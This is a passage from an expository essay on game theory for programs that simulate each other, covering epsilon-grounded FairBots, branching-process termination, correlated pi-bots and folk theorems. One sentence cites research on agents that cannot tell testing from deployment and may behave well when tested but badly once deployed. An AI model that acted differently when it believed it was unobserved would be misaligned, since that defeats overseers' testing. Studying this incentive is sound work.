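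### Why only the opponent's last move

The π-bot can base its choice on only one move by its opponent, whereas a player in the tenth round of a repeated game knows nine earlier moves by each player. The simulated opponent may have run a long chain of simulations before choosing its move, but the simulator returns only the move.

This rules out some well-known strategies. Filan mentioned one that repeats its last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected. A π-bot can't play it because it doesn't know its own previous move. The simulated opponent may have seen a move by a simulated copy of the bot, but the bot never learns what that move was. A π-bot also can't cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever, because that requires remembering whether anyone has defected.

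Calling the simulator again would not recover the missing history, because a second call draws fresh random numbers and starts a new chain, usually of a different length. It only returns another sample of the opponent's behaviour. More calls also make it harder to ensure that the programs finish.

### Why an unknown stopping point works

The argument that cooperation unravels in a repeated game requires a known last round, so it doesn't apply if the game can always continue for another round. In such a game, a player who cooperates always has the same chance, 1 − ε, of benefiting in the next round.

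A chain of ε-grounded FairBots works the same way. To exploit it, a deviator would have to recognise the real game and defect only then. A program can learn about the simulations it starts, but it cannot detect whether another program is simulating it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* makes the same point about a later version of the bot, and compares simulated programs to players who don't know whether they are in the final round.

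A deviator can distinguish a fixed-depth copier's simulation from the real game, because the copier tests its opponent against a shallower copier. An ε-grounded FairBot tests its opponent against the same FairBot, so a deviator can't distinguish the two by running experiments on the bot.

Capping the depth would bring the problem back, even if the program kept its random branch. Suppose the real program is F10, which cooperates with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies its opponent's move against F9. F9 does the same using F8, and so on down to F0, which always cooperates. A deviator needs to distinguish F10 from F9, and can do so with E10, one of the exploiters from the previous section. F9 always cooperates with E10, because every chain ends in a cooperating program. F10 defects against E10 about 35% of the time, because the chain reaches always-defect before F0 if no random branch stops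 it.

The deviator can run its opponent against E10 a hundred times and defect if it sees any defection. It will then cooperate with F9, pass F10's test, and score almost exactly 4 against F10.

With a higher cap, this attack requires many more simulations. At a cap of 1,000, the corresponding test would give different results less than once in 10⁴⁵ runs. Slepnev's rules allow any number of simulations, so two copies of the capped program are still not an equilibrium, but no deviator on a real computer could run enough tests to benefit.

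### The objection about running time

Filan's main objection in the February 2026 interview was that the ε-grounded FairBot seems wasteful. Two copies simulate each other (1 − ε)/ε times on average, even though they were certain to cooperate from the start. The smaller ε is, the longer this takes. Filan contrasted this with programs that look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, which take only as long as finding the proof.

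Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that the programs could reach the same result without running every simulation. Compilers, which translate source code into a form a computer can run, already look for calculations that they can simplify. A suitable compiler could recognise that two π-bots will keep calling each other until one of them stops. It would then:

1. draw the length of the chain from the geometric distribution;
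2. draw an opening move for the program at the end of the chain;
3. apply the two programs' responses in turn until it reaches the real move.

When two ε-grounded FairBots play each other, the opening move is always to cooperate and every response copies the move before it. The compiler could detect that the result will be "cooperate" however long the chain is, and skip the simulations. Filan pointed out that this amounts to checking for certain proofs. Oesterheld agreed, but said the compiler would only need to recognise a few specific patterns, as existing compilers do, and would not have to search for proofs in general.

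This shortcut requires access to both programs' code, which opaque programs don't have. The simulator's builder does, because the simulator must be able to run every program. The simulator could recognise two π-bots and return a move with the correct probabilities, without revealing anything more to the programs. The saving would be smaller for an unfamiliar opponent that the simulator could only run in the ordinary way.

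Without a shortcut, long chains are a problem when the other program has a time limit. BudgetBot copies its opponent but defects if a simulation takes more than a second, and Willis notes in *A failed solution to open-source game theory* that it can time out against the ε-grounded FairBot. Suppose a second is long enough for BudgetBot's chain to include 100 runs of the FairBot. BudgetBot then times out in about one game in 38,000 with ε = 0.1, but in 37% of games with ε = 0.01. It times out just as often when the FairBot simulates it, so the FairBot copies many of those defections, and both programs average about 2.3 points instead of 3.

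A larger ε would avoid most of these failures, and cooperation remains a best reply for any ε up to 2/3. But with a larger ε, the program gives away more points to opponents that defect regardless.

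## How many simulations a program can afford

The ε-grounded FairBot runs its opponent at most once, and a single run of an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time will show a defection one time in ten. More runs would give a better estimate of how often the opponent cooperates, and Slepnev's rules allow any number of them.

A commenter on the 2009 post suggested a program that simulates the opponent's reaction many times to estimate how likely the opponent is to defect, and cooperates only if the estimate is below a fixed limit. According to another comment, such a program might not finish. If it always begins by running its opponent twice, then against a copy of itself each of those runs starts two more, and the number of simulations keeps doubling without end.

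If a program randomly chooses to act without simulating on some runs, some of these branches end early. Whether enough of them end early depends on how many simulations each run starts on average.

### When a tree of simulations ends

Mathematicians call a tree that grows in this way a branching process. In 1873 Francis Galton posed the best-known version of the problem when he asked what share of surnames will die out if every man has no sons, one son, two sons and so on with known probabilities. A run of a program corresponds to a man, and the simulations it starts are his sons.

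Suppose each run starts m further runs on average, independently of all the others. There are three cases:

- If m is below 1, the tree ends with probability 1. It contains 1/(1 − m) runs on average, counting the one at the top, because the levels of the tree have average sizes 1, m, m² and so on.
- If m is exactly 1, the tree still ends with probability 1, but its average size is infinite. The exception is a program that always starts exactly one simulation, whose tree never ends.
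- If m is above 1, there is some chance that the tree never ends.

The ε-grounded FairBot is the case m = 1 − ε, and the plain copier is the exception at m = 1.

Now take a program that cooperates at once with probability 0.4 and otherwise runs its opponent twice. Against its copy, m is 1.2. Let h be the probability that a run finishes. It finishes if it stops at once, or if it starts two simulations and both finish, so

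h = 0.4 + 0.6h².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. The number 1 always solves an equation of this kind, and Henry William Watson, who answered Galton's question, wrongly concluded from this that every surname must die out. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives a short argument that the smaller solution is the correct one. The chance that a run finishes without starting any simulation is 0.4, which is below 2/3. If the chance of finishing within some number of levels is at most 2/3, then the chance of finishing within one more level is at most 0.4 + 0.6 × (2/3)², which is again 2/3. The chance therefore never exceeds 2/3, however many levels one allows. It is 50% after one level of simulations and 65% after ten.

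In a game between two copies, each real program has its own tree, so both programs finish in only four out of nine games. The table shows how the result changes with the probability of simulating twice.

| Probability of simulating twice | m | Probability that the tree ends | Mean number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.6 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **0.4** | 0.8 | 1 | 5 |
| **0.5** | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
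| **0.6** | 1.2 | 2/3 | Infinite |
| **0.8** | 1.6 | 1/4 | Infinite |
| **1** | 2 | 0 | Infinite |

In the row for 0.5, half of the trees consist of a single run and every tree ends with probability 1, but very large trees are common enough to make the average number of runs infinite. About 8% of the trees contain more than 100 runs, 0.8% more than 10,000, and 0.08% more than a million. Each time the size goes up by a factor of 100, the probability falls only by a factor of 10.

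*Reasoning about Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2016), which develops methods for analysing programs that make random choices and call themselves, uses the term "positive almost-sure termination" for finishing with probability 1 in finite expected time. A program with a finite expected running time always finishes with probability 1, but the case m = 1 shows that the reverse is false. Slepnev asked only that programs finish with probability 1, but anyone running them would want m safely below 1.

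### What the extra samples buy

A program might try to match its opponent's behaviour by running the opponent a thousand times, then cooperating with a probability equal to the share of runs in which the opponent cooperated. On average, this program cooperates exactly as often as one that runs the opponent once and copies the result. The payoff formula depends only on these average probabilities, so the other 999 runs don't change the expected payoffs.

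Extra runs matter only if the program responds to them in some other way, such as by applying the fixed limit the commenter proposed. But a limit above zero lets opponents defect some of the time without being punished. If the program tolerates anything below 10%, and its estimates are accurate, an opponent does best to defect slightly less than 10% of the time. It then scores almost 3.1, and the tolerant program scores about 2.7.

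A stricter program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent k times, cooperating only if the opponent cooperates in every run. Call it the strict sampler. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability p, it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)pᵏ, so the opponent's expected payoff is

1 − p + 3ε + 3(1 − ε)pᵏ.

The opponent's expected payoff is linear in p if k is 1 and convex if k is larger, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1. The opponent gets 3 by always cooperating and 1 + 3ε by always defecting. Cooperation is therefore a best reply if ε is at most 2/3, as it was for the ε-grounded FairBot.

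The need for the program to finish sets a limit in the other direction. Against its copy, the strict sampler starts k(1 − ε) simulations on average. For it to finish, this average must not exceed 1, so ε must be at least 1 − 1/k.

| Runs (k) | Values of ε that give a cooperative program equilibrium | Smallest loss against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Above 0, up to 2/3 | As close to 0 as the author likes |
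| **2** | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0.5 points |
| **3** | 2/3 only | 0.67 points |
| **4 or more** | None | – |

The last column compares the program's payoff with the 1 point that always-defect would get against the same opponent. A program that takes two samples has to cooperate blindly at least half the time, which always-defect exploits. With three samples, the only value of ε that works gives a simulation tree of infinite average size.

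In return, the strict sampler punishes rare defections slightly more. Suppose the opponent defects once in ten million games. A strict sampler that takes two samples half the time will see a simulated defection, and defect in response, about once in ten million games too. The opponent then loses 3 points for every point it gains by defecting, compared with 2.7 against an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1. But the strict sampler loses 0.5 points against always-defect, up from 0.1 for the FairBot.

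In general, a strict sampler punishes rare defections m times as often as they occur, where m is the average number of simulations it starts against a cooperating opponent. It finishes against a copy of itself only if m is at most 1, so a strict sampler that finishes cannot punish rare defections more often than they occur.

A second simulation is more obviously useful to a program with two opponents. If it simulates both of them with probability 1 − ε, then m is 2(1 − ε), and games between three such programs can run forever if ε is below 1/2. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that one simulation is sometimes enough. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player who cooperates gives 1 point to everyone, including themselves, and each player who defects keeps 2 points instead. A program can simulate one of the other two players, chosen at random, and copy the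 result. If one player starts defecting with some small probability, each of the others defects (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) times as often, partly because they also copy each other's defections. The deviator gains 1 point per defection and loses 1 point each time another player defects, so the programs are an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3.

### The centipede and its three exercises

Slepnev's centipede was an attempt at the most general reasonable program for this problem. The programmer picks a number N and a list of probabilities, and one of the program's steps simulates the opponent's reaction to the centipede itself. A comment under Slepnev's post described a wider class of programs, decision graphs whose nodes throw dice and branch, simulate the opponent and branch, cooperate, or defect. The post set three exercises about the centipede. The answers below apply to decision graphs that simulate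 only the current game, and they do not depend on the exact order of the centipede's steps.

The first exercise asks when the program cooperates with its own copy. It does so with probability 1 if it meets two conditions:

1. It never defects unless one of its simulations has returned "defect".
2. When every simulation returns "cooperate", it makes at most one simulation on average, and sometimes makes none.

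If the program always cooperates with its copy, then every simulation in the tree must return "cooperate". A program that breaks the first condition could defect after seeing only cooperation, so it would sometimes defect against its copy. If the program meets that condition, the runs that make no simulations all cooperate, so the runs that started them see only cooperation and cooperate too, and so on up the tree. The tree is then a branching process, and the second condition is required for it to end.

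After seeing a defection, the program could start a thousand more simulations without any risk of running forever against its copy, because its copy never defects. These extra simulations can't make it harsher than a program that always defects after seeing a defection, but they can make it more forgiving.

The second exercise is to find when the program "wins" against a randomising opponent, which simulates nothing and cooperates with a fixed probability r. If winning means earning more than always-defect would, the program never wins. Always-defect earns 1 + 3r on average, and the program earns less the more often it cooperates.

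If winning means outscoring the opponent, a program must cooperate less often than its opponent. The ε-grounded FairBot never does, because it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)r, which exceeds the opponent's probability r unless r = 1. A strict sampler with k = 2 and ε = 0.4 can, because it cooperates with probability 0.4 + 0.6r², which is less than r when r is between 2/3 and 1. Against an opponent that cooperates 80% of the time, it cooperates 78.4% of the time and finishes 0.064 points ahead on average.

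This is also the program whose tree ends with probability 2/3, and the third exercise is to find the connection. The strict sampler cooperates with the randomising opponent if every simulation it starts returns "cooperate", and each does so with probability r. It finishes against its copy if every simulation it starts finishes, and each does so with probability h. Both calculations use the same function g, where g(x) is the probability that all the simulations in a run succeed when each succeeds with probability x. The program outscores the randomiser if g(r) is less than r, and its chance of finishing against its copy is the smallest solution of g(h) = h.

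At x = 0, g(x) cannot be below x. If g(x) is below x at some later point r, then g(x) = x somewhere before r, so the chance of finishing is less than 1. A strict sampler that outscores any simple randomising opponent therefore sometimes runs forever against its own copy.

The result extends to the whole class of decision graphs. A program that always cooperates with its copy also cooperates with the randomiser whenever all its simulations return "cooperate". If the randomiser cooperates with a probability r below 1, this alone happens more than a share r of the time. The program may also cooperate in other cases, which would widen the gap. Therefore, **a program of this kind that always cooperates with its copy scores less than every opponent that cooperates with a fixed probability below 1.** Tit-for-tat has a similar weakness in the repeated game.

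The reverse isn't true of every program. Suppose a program simulates its opponent twice with probability 0.6 and cooperates if either run returns "cooperate". It never outscores a simple randomiser, but when it plays its copy, the tree of simulations still ends only two times in three. Its author could fix this by starting the second simulation only if the first returns "defect". The program would then play exactly as before against every simple randomiser, and would finish against its copy.

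The second condition also limits which payoff tables allow cooperation. If defecting against a cooperator scores 7 instead of 4, a program would have to punish rare defections at least 4/3 times as often as they occur to deter them, so copying every defection is not enough. A program that averages m simulations when it sees only cooperation can punish rare defections at most m times as often as they occur, and m is at most 1. An opponent that defects in one game out of six therefore scores at least 3.08 against any program in this class that always cooperates with its copy. Two exact-copy programs, which can read each other's code, would still be an equilibrium in that game.

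### When two different programs meet

A program's author can check that it finishes against its own copy, but its opponent will usually be a different program. Slepnev conjectured that two programs that each finish against themselves always finish against each other. If this had been true, the tournament would have had a natural entry rule, because each participant would only have had to test their own program against itself.

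The first counterexample a commenter offered compared the two programs' source code, which the rules forbid. The counterexample that held up matched always-defect against the program that may keep simulating until it sees cooperation. When that program plays a copy of itself, each run needs at most one simulation, because every run that finishes returns "cooperate", and the tree of simulations contains only two runs on average.

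An endless loop is not essential to the failure. Consider two programs that double-check before doing something they might regret:

- The first cooperates at once with probability 0.1. Otherwise it runs its opponent once. If it sees cooperation, it cooperates. If it sees defection, it runs the opponent eleven more times and goes with the majority.
- The second defects at once with probability 0.1. Otherwise it runs its opponent once. If it sees defection, it defects. If it sees cooperation, it runs the opponent eleven more times and goes with the majority.

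Neither program makes more than twelve simulations in one run. Each finishes against its own copy after ten runs on average, because it never gets the result that triggers its double-check. When the two programs play each other, the runs that stop at once return the result that triggers the other program's double-check. All eleven further simulations must then finish, and each has only about a 10% chance of doing so. Each real program therefore finishes about 10% of the time, almost always because it didn't simulate at all, and both finish in about one game in a hundred.

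In both counterexamples, the number of simulations a program starts depends on what its earlier simulations returned. The conjecture is true for programs without this dependence. Suppose program A starts mₐ simulations of the current game on average and program B starts m_b, regardless of the results or the opponent. Since each program finishes when it plays a copy of itself, neither average is above 1, and neither program always starts exactly one simulation.

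When A plays B, the levels of the tree alternate between the two programs. Each run of A starts mₐ runs of B on average, and each of those starts m_b runs of A on average. The runs of A, which occupy every second level, therefore form a branching process with an average of mₐ × m_b. Since mₐ and m_b are each at most 1, so is their product, and the process ends with probability 1 unless both programs always start exactly one simulation, a case already excluded.

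Only the product of the two programs' average numbers of simulations, mₐm_b, has to be at most 1, so one program can run more simulations if the other runs fewer. If program A always simulates twice, it never finishes against its copy, but against an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.6, the product is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the tree of simulations ends. Starting from A, this tree contains an average of (1 + mₐ)/(1 − mₐm_b) = 15 runs.

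Letting the two programs differ still doesn't make cooperation possible when defecting against a cooperator scores 7. Both players would gain by defecting against a cooperator, so each program would have to run at least 4/3 simulations on average as long as its simulations return only cooperation. The product of the two averages would be at least 16/9, which is too high. But in a game where only one player would gain by defecting against a cooperator, only one program needs to run simulations.

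### When only one side needs to simulate

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* has an example of this kind. The first player receives $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player. If the first player sends the money, it doubles to $6, and the second player can keep all of it or return $4. If the second player is fair and returns $4, the first player ends with $4 and the second with $2.

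The second player submits a program that is always fair and never simulates anything. The first player's program runs it twice and sends the money only if it is fair both times. The product of the two programs' simulation counts is therefore 0, so neither program can run forever.

Two runs are exactly enough. With only one, the second player could submit a program that is greedy a quarter of the time. The first player would then send the money in 75% of games. The second player would average $3 in those games and $2.25 overall, instead of $2. With two runs, the first player would send the money in only 56% of games, and the second player's overall average would fall to $1.69.

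The number of samples needed follows from the payoffs. Being greedy instead of fair gains the second player $4 when the money arrives, while failing a test loses the $2 that fairness would have earned. Rare greed is therefore unprofitable if there are at least 4/2 = 2 tests for each real decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this ratio is 1/3, so a program there can manage with less than one simulation on average.

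*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies a related problem in which a simulator can test an agent several times and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. Because the agent cannot tell a test from deployment, it has an incentive to behave well most of the time, if not always, even if it would rather behave badly once deployed.

These examples all assume that the tester is committed to a rule. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the tester is free to choose the best response to the simulation's result. In its main example, Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for a $100,000 investment. If she invests and the robot cooperates, each of them gains $20,000. If it defects, it takes her $100,000. If she walks out, neither gains nor loses anything. Without simulation, the robot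 would always defect, so Alice would walk out.

Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot before deciding. If the simulation reveals the robot's actual move, including the outcome of its random draws, both players can do better than before. In equilibrium, Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes invests without simulating, while Bob usually sends a robot that cooperates but occasionally one that defects.

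The result changes if the robot has a source of randomness that Alice can't predict. Her simulation then reveals only the probability that it will cooperate. Bob can replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still rather invest than walk out. He can keep lowering the probability to 85%, where her expected profit just covers the cost of simulating. Once she has simulated, she can't recover that cost, so he can go down to about 83%, where investing is worth no more to her than walking out. But then she has no reason to pay for the simulation. The only equilibrium is again for Alice to walk out.

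Kovařík and colleagues proved that this kind of simulation does not help both players in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's choice before acting. Their Alice has the same problem as the program that tolerates up to 10% defection. She knows the robot's exact probability of defecting, which she could not learn from any finite number of samples, but this knowledge doesn't help her because she will accept any probability that leaves her slightly better off.

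If simulation were free and she could commit to a cruder rule, she could protect herself by running the robot four times and investing only if it cooperated every time. Bob gains $80,000 if his robot defects on a real investment and loses $20,000 if it fails a test, so four tests are just enough to make full cooperation his best choice. A robot that cooperated 90% of the time would pass all four tests 66% of the time and earn him about $18,400 on average, less than the $20,000 from a robot that always cooperates. Kovařík and colleagues leave simulation by repeated random samples to future work.

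Commitment matters even more in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who learns the opponent's probability of cooperating and then chooses the best response will defect whatever that probability is. The ε-grounded FairBot can reward cooperation because its author has already submitted a program that copies the opponent's simulated move.

Knowing only the probabilities can still help in other games. In a second version of the investment example, Alice can also trust the robot partially, gaining $10,000 if it cooperates and losing $25,000 if it defects. If Bob's robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she switches from full to partial trust, which costs him money. He therefore has it cooperate about 88% of the time, where full trust is still worth almost $6,000 to her before the cost of simulating. If simulation is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which both players profit. Kovařík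 and colleagues found a similar benefit in games where the players must both trust each other and coordinate on one of several possible deals.

In other games, it is better if the simulator can't predict the random draws. Suppose Bob must keep his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice could simulate his exact choices, she would learn the password and steal the money, so he would refuse to deal with her. But he can cooperate safely if he generates the password at random and she can learn only his probabilities. Slepnev's simulator gives the same protection as long as each call draws fresh numbers, because every run of Bob's robot would produce a different password.

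## Simulating several rounds by controlling the random numbers

A program that simulates its opponent with fresh random numbers can run only about one simulation per run if it is to finish, because each branch of the tree of simulations stops at random, independently of the others. If every branch stopped at the same point, a program could run many simulations and still finish. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer make the branches stop together by letting a program choose the random numbers that a simulated program receives.

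This requires a stronger simulator than the one in Slepnev's problem, which always draws fresh numbers and returns only a move. There are three additions:

- The caller can specify the random numbers for each simulation.
- In one version of the game, the real programs all receive the same list of random numbers, as well as a private list each.
- The simulator can report whether a simulated program read its private numbers.

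None of these lets a program read its opponent's code, although the third reveals something about how the opponent arrived at its move.

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggested thinking of randomness as part of a program's input. Before the program runs, it receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and reads from the list whenever it needs a random number. The program itself is deterministic, so running it twice against the same opponent with the same list gives the same move.

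### Three simulated rounds and a real one

Cooper and colleagues call their program the correlated ε-grounded π-bot. Like the original π-bot, it turns a strategy π for a repeated game into a program for a single round. The difference is that π can now use every player's moves in all the earlier rounds. For two players, the program is:

```
T = how many shared numbers come before the first one below ε
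for round = 1 to T:
    drop the first (T + 1 − round) shared numbers
    simulate both programs with the rest, and record their moves
return π's move after this history
```

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the shared list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T is 3. The program treats the real game as round 4 and simulates rounds 1 to 3.

| Round | List that both programs receive | Rounds they simulate |
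|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.04, … | None |
| **2** | 0.81, 0.04, … | 1 |
| **3** | 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | 1 and 2 |
| **4 (real)** | 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | 1, 2 and 3 |

In round 1, the list starts with a number below 0.1, so both simulated programs immediately make their opening moves. In round 2, each simulated program first simulates round 1 and then responds to it. In round 3, each responds to rounds 1 and 2. The real program now has a history of three rounds, and π chooses its move.

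For example, π could be grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Two bots that use it cooperate in all three simulated rounds and then in the real one. Against always-defect, the simulated bot cooperates in round 1 and defects in rounds 2 and 3, and the real bot defects.

Unlike the original π-bot, the correlated bot can play grim trigger or base its choice on its own last move, because it simulates both itself and its opponent in every earlier round.

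### Why the simulations end

Every simulated program receives a list with at least one number removed from the front, so it has fewer earlier rounds to simulate than the program that called it. A program in round 1 has nothing left to simulate. The chain of simulations is therefore at most T deep, and T is finite with probability 1. Every branch stops at the same number, 0.04 in the example.

The tree can still be very large. With two players, the real program in round 4 directly starts six simulations, which start others, making 27 runs in total, including its own. Each additional round triples the total. When T is 9, the average for ε = 0.1, there are 19,683 runs. The average number of runs over all values of T is infinite unless ε is above 2/3, even though the program always finishes.

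Almost all of these runs are repeats. Each round has only two distinct simulations, one for each program, and repeating a simulation with the same random numbers must return the same move. Cooper and colleagues point out that the results can be stored and reused, which makes the average running time finite. With ε = 0.1, each real program then needs 18 simulations on average. Results from Slepnev's simulator could not be reused this way, because a second call is supposed to return a new sample.

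The programs also finish if they use different values of ε. If one uses 0.1 and the other 0.2, both have stopped by the first random number below 0.1. But they may arrive at different round numbers, so they are no longer playing an ordinary repeated game.

### What a simulated program can know

A program whose list begins 0.35, 0.81, 0.04 can tell that it is in round 3, but not whether another program has removed numbers from the front, because the remaining numbers are just as random as a complete list. It is in the same position as a player in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round.

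With ε = 0.1, there is a 10% chance that round 3 is the real game, a 9% chance that exactly one more round follows, an 8.1% chance that two follow, and so on. Kovarik and colleagues derive the same probabilities for an agent playing a closely related game without knowing whether it is being simulated. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities in some similar puzzles, such as those where someone forgets having woken up before, but most of the competing methods agree here because an agent knows how many simulated rounds it has seen when it acts, and it acts after that exact number only once per game.

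This uncertainty deters defection. Suppose a program plans to start defecting in round 3 against a grim-trigger bot. If round 3 is real, the program gains 1 point. If a later round is real, both programs defect in it, and the deviator loses 2 points by scoring 1 instead of 3. A later round is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely to be real as round 3. Cooperation is therefore a best reply if 2(1 − ε)/ε is at least 1, which again means that ε is at most 2/3.

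### Why private random numbers raise a flag

If a simulated program's move depended on its private numbers, the history would no longer predict what the program does in the real game. Running every simulation with the caller's private numbers wouldn't solve this, because the two real programs have different private numbers and would get different histories.

Cooper and colleagues therefore have the simulator return a special symbol in place of the move whenever the simulated program has read a private number. The strategy π can treat this symbol as a defection or respond to it in any other way. The simulator checks whether the program read the numbers because no general method can determine whether they affected its move. A program may still pass its private list to another simulation without reading it.

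The penalty can be severe. Suppose an opponent reads a private number in every round and uses it to defect 5% of the time. It would score 2.915 against an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1. Against a grim-trigger bot that treats the symbol as a defection, it would score 0.35, because that bot would cooperate only when it was in round 1, which is 10% of the time.

Filan objected that players might reasonably expect to be allowed to use their own random numbers. Oesterheld agreed that punishing players for this may be unnecessary when it does no harm, but thought punishment could matter in some games. For example, if a thief randomly picks one of 20 resources to steal, the others may be able to stop the theft only if they can predict the choice.

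A program can harmlessly use its private random numbers to choose a password, as Bob did in the previous section. If it avoided them, it would have to generate the password from the shared list. Every other program could then work out the password, and only the threat of punishment would keep those programs from using it.

### Finding out who defected first

Seeing several rounds matters most when there are more than two players. One example in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* has two players, here called Ann and Ben, who can cooperate or defect, and a third, here called the judge, who can only move points between them.

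If Ann cooperates, each of the three players gets 3 points. If she defects, she gets 8 and the others get nothing from her. Ben has the same choice. The judge can leave the payoffs alone, take 3 points from Ann and give them to Ben, or do the reverse. If Ann and Ben both cooperate and the judge does nothing, everyone scores 6.

Ann gains 5 points by defecting. Ben can take 3 points from her by defecting in response, and the judge can take another 3, so both penalties are needed to outweigh her gain.

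A program that can run only one simulation can't coordinate these penalties. Suppose the judge simulates Ann or Ben with equal probability and punishes that player for defecting. If Ann starts defecting and Ben copies her, the judge is as likely to punish Ben as Ann. The judge's transfers cancel out on average, so Ann loses at most 3 points for every 5 she gains.

The judge can't deter both players by simulating Ann more often. To deter her, it would have to simulate her at least 67 percentage points more often than Ben, and then Ben could safely defect. Punishing the player it didn't simulate fails in a similar way.

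In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, one simulation was enough because a player could punish everyone by defecting, without knowing who had defected first. Here the judge needs to know who defected first, and a program that sees the whole history can find out. The judge's program takes points from that player, while Ann's and Ben's programs defect if anyone has defected before. All three then cooperate in equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/6.

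### What shared random numbers make possible

A folk theorem shows that a very wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved one for programs that compare each other's text, and Cooper and colleagues proved one for correlated ε-grounded π-bots with any number of players. These programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves, provided each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. How small ε must be depends on the game.

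As with the original π-bot, payoffs in the program game match the average payoffs per round in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, provided all players except one submit correlated bots. The programs can then follow an agreed sequence of moves and punish the first player who departs from it, a standard method in repeated games.

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik and colleagues reach the same range of outcomes using the earlier device that shows all the players a simulation of their game. This time, the simulated players have the device too. Before each pair of players moves, the device usually shows them a simulation, but some of the time, say 1%, it runs none. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and the real interaction corresponds to the last.

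Only the real interaction affects the payoffs, whereas in an ordinary repeated game every round does. Kovarik and colleagues show that this doesn't change the players' incentives. If the device continues with probability p, round k + 1 is the real one with probability pᵏ(1 − p). That round has the same weight in the average payoff of a repeated game that continues with probability p.

In effect, the correlated bots build this device themselves. Each runs its own simulations, but the shared list ensures that they all get the same history.

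A trusted third party could run the device instead. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, Alice and Bob each want to give more to a charity if the other does too. They authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 for each of them, and each submits a program that takes the amounts from earlier simulated rounds and returns a new amount. Since the programs receive only these numbers, they can't tell a simulation from the real donation. Simulations would be much harder to disguise if the programs had to send the money from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, because each one would need a convincing copy of the bank's website.

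The wide range of possible outcomes has drawbacks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the folk theorem includes an equilibrium where one player always cooperates and scores 1.05, while the other cooperates only 35% of the time and scores 3.65. The first player accepts this because deviating would bring permanent defection and a score of about 1. Oesterheld told Filan that he had very mixed feelings about folk theorems for this reason, and Filan added that having more equilibria makes it harder for players to settle on the same one.

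Kovarik and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect that players would have to choose to use such a device, and would do so only if they all expected to gain. This is a good reason to think the device wouldn't leave anyone worse off than under mutual defection, but it doesn't rule out an agreement that gives nearly all the gains to one side.

### Agreeing on the random numbers

Correlated bots work as intended only if their programmers agree on the shared list, the value of ε and the rule for finding the current round. Filan pointed out that the real world has many public sources of randomness and no obvious way to choose among them. Oesterheld accepted that this is a drawback the original π-bot doesn't have.

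If there is no public source of random numbers, the players could create one. Each author puts a randomly chosen list of numbers in their program. The programs add the lists together number by number and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result is random if even one author chose at random, so nobody can bias it alone. Opaque programs can't read each other's lists, so in Slepnev's problem the organisers would have to collect and combine them.

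A real program can store only a short random seed and generate the list from that. This makes the number of possible lists finite, so there is a highest round that any of them can reach. A program that could detect this round could defect safely there, because it would have to be in the real game. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long seeds, the highest round would take too much computation to find and occur too rarely to be worth exploiting, but they leave the question open.

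*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses a similar method for players with private information. In one example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover where it is vulnerable. The country would admit them only if the other side were committed not to exploit what the inspectors learned.

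Their programs reveal information under conditions of this kind. A shared random signal determines whether all the programs at the same depth stop. If they continue, each one simulates all the others, then carries out the agreement if the others do and otherwise punishes whoever deviated. One earlier round is enough because these programs reveal the exact probabilities of their moves, so the other programs don't have to infer them from samples.

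### Playing without a shared list

The uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bot is almost the same program, but each real program has only its own list, which it passes to every program it simulates. Its simulations therefore agree with one another but not with those of the other real programs.

Oesterheld described to Filan what can go wrong when two players try to punish a third, Alice, but use different random numbers in their simulations. In the first player's simulations, Alice defects and both of the others punish her, so the first player punishes her in the real game. The second player sees a simulated history in which everyone cooperated, so it cooperates, and the first player punishes Alice alone.

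This does no harm if the payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's score is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. Expected scores then depend only on the probability of each move, so it makes no difference whether two punishments happen in the same game. Cooper and colleagues prove that uncorrelated bots have a full folk theorem for all games of this kind. The game with Ann, Ben and the judge is one of them, and the limit on ε is still 1/6.

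It does matter in their example of a game where three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, and the other two get nothing. Any pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if at least two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce an equal split and everyone gets 9 after fees, whatever the third pirate does.

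With a shared list, the other two pirates see the same defection and both hire lawyers. The defector gains 4 pieces if it first defects in the real round, and loses 1 if the real round comes later. All three therefore cooperate in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/5.

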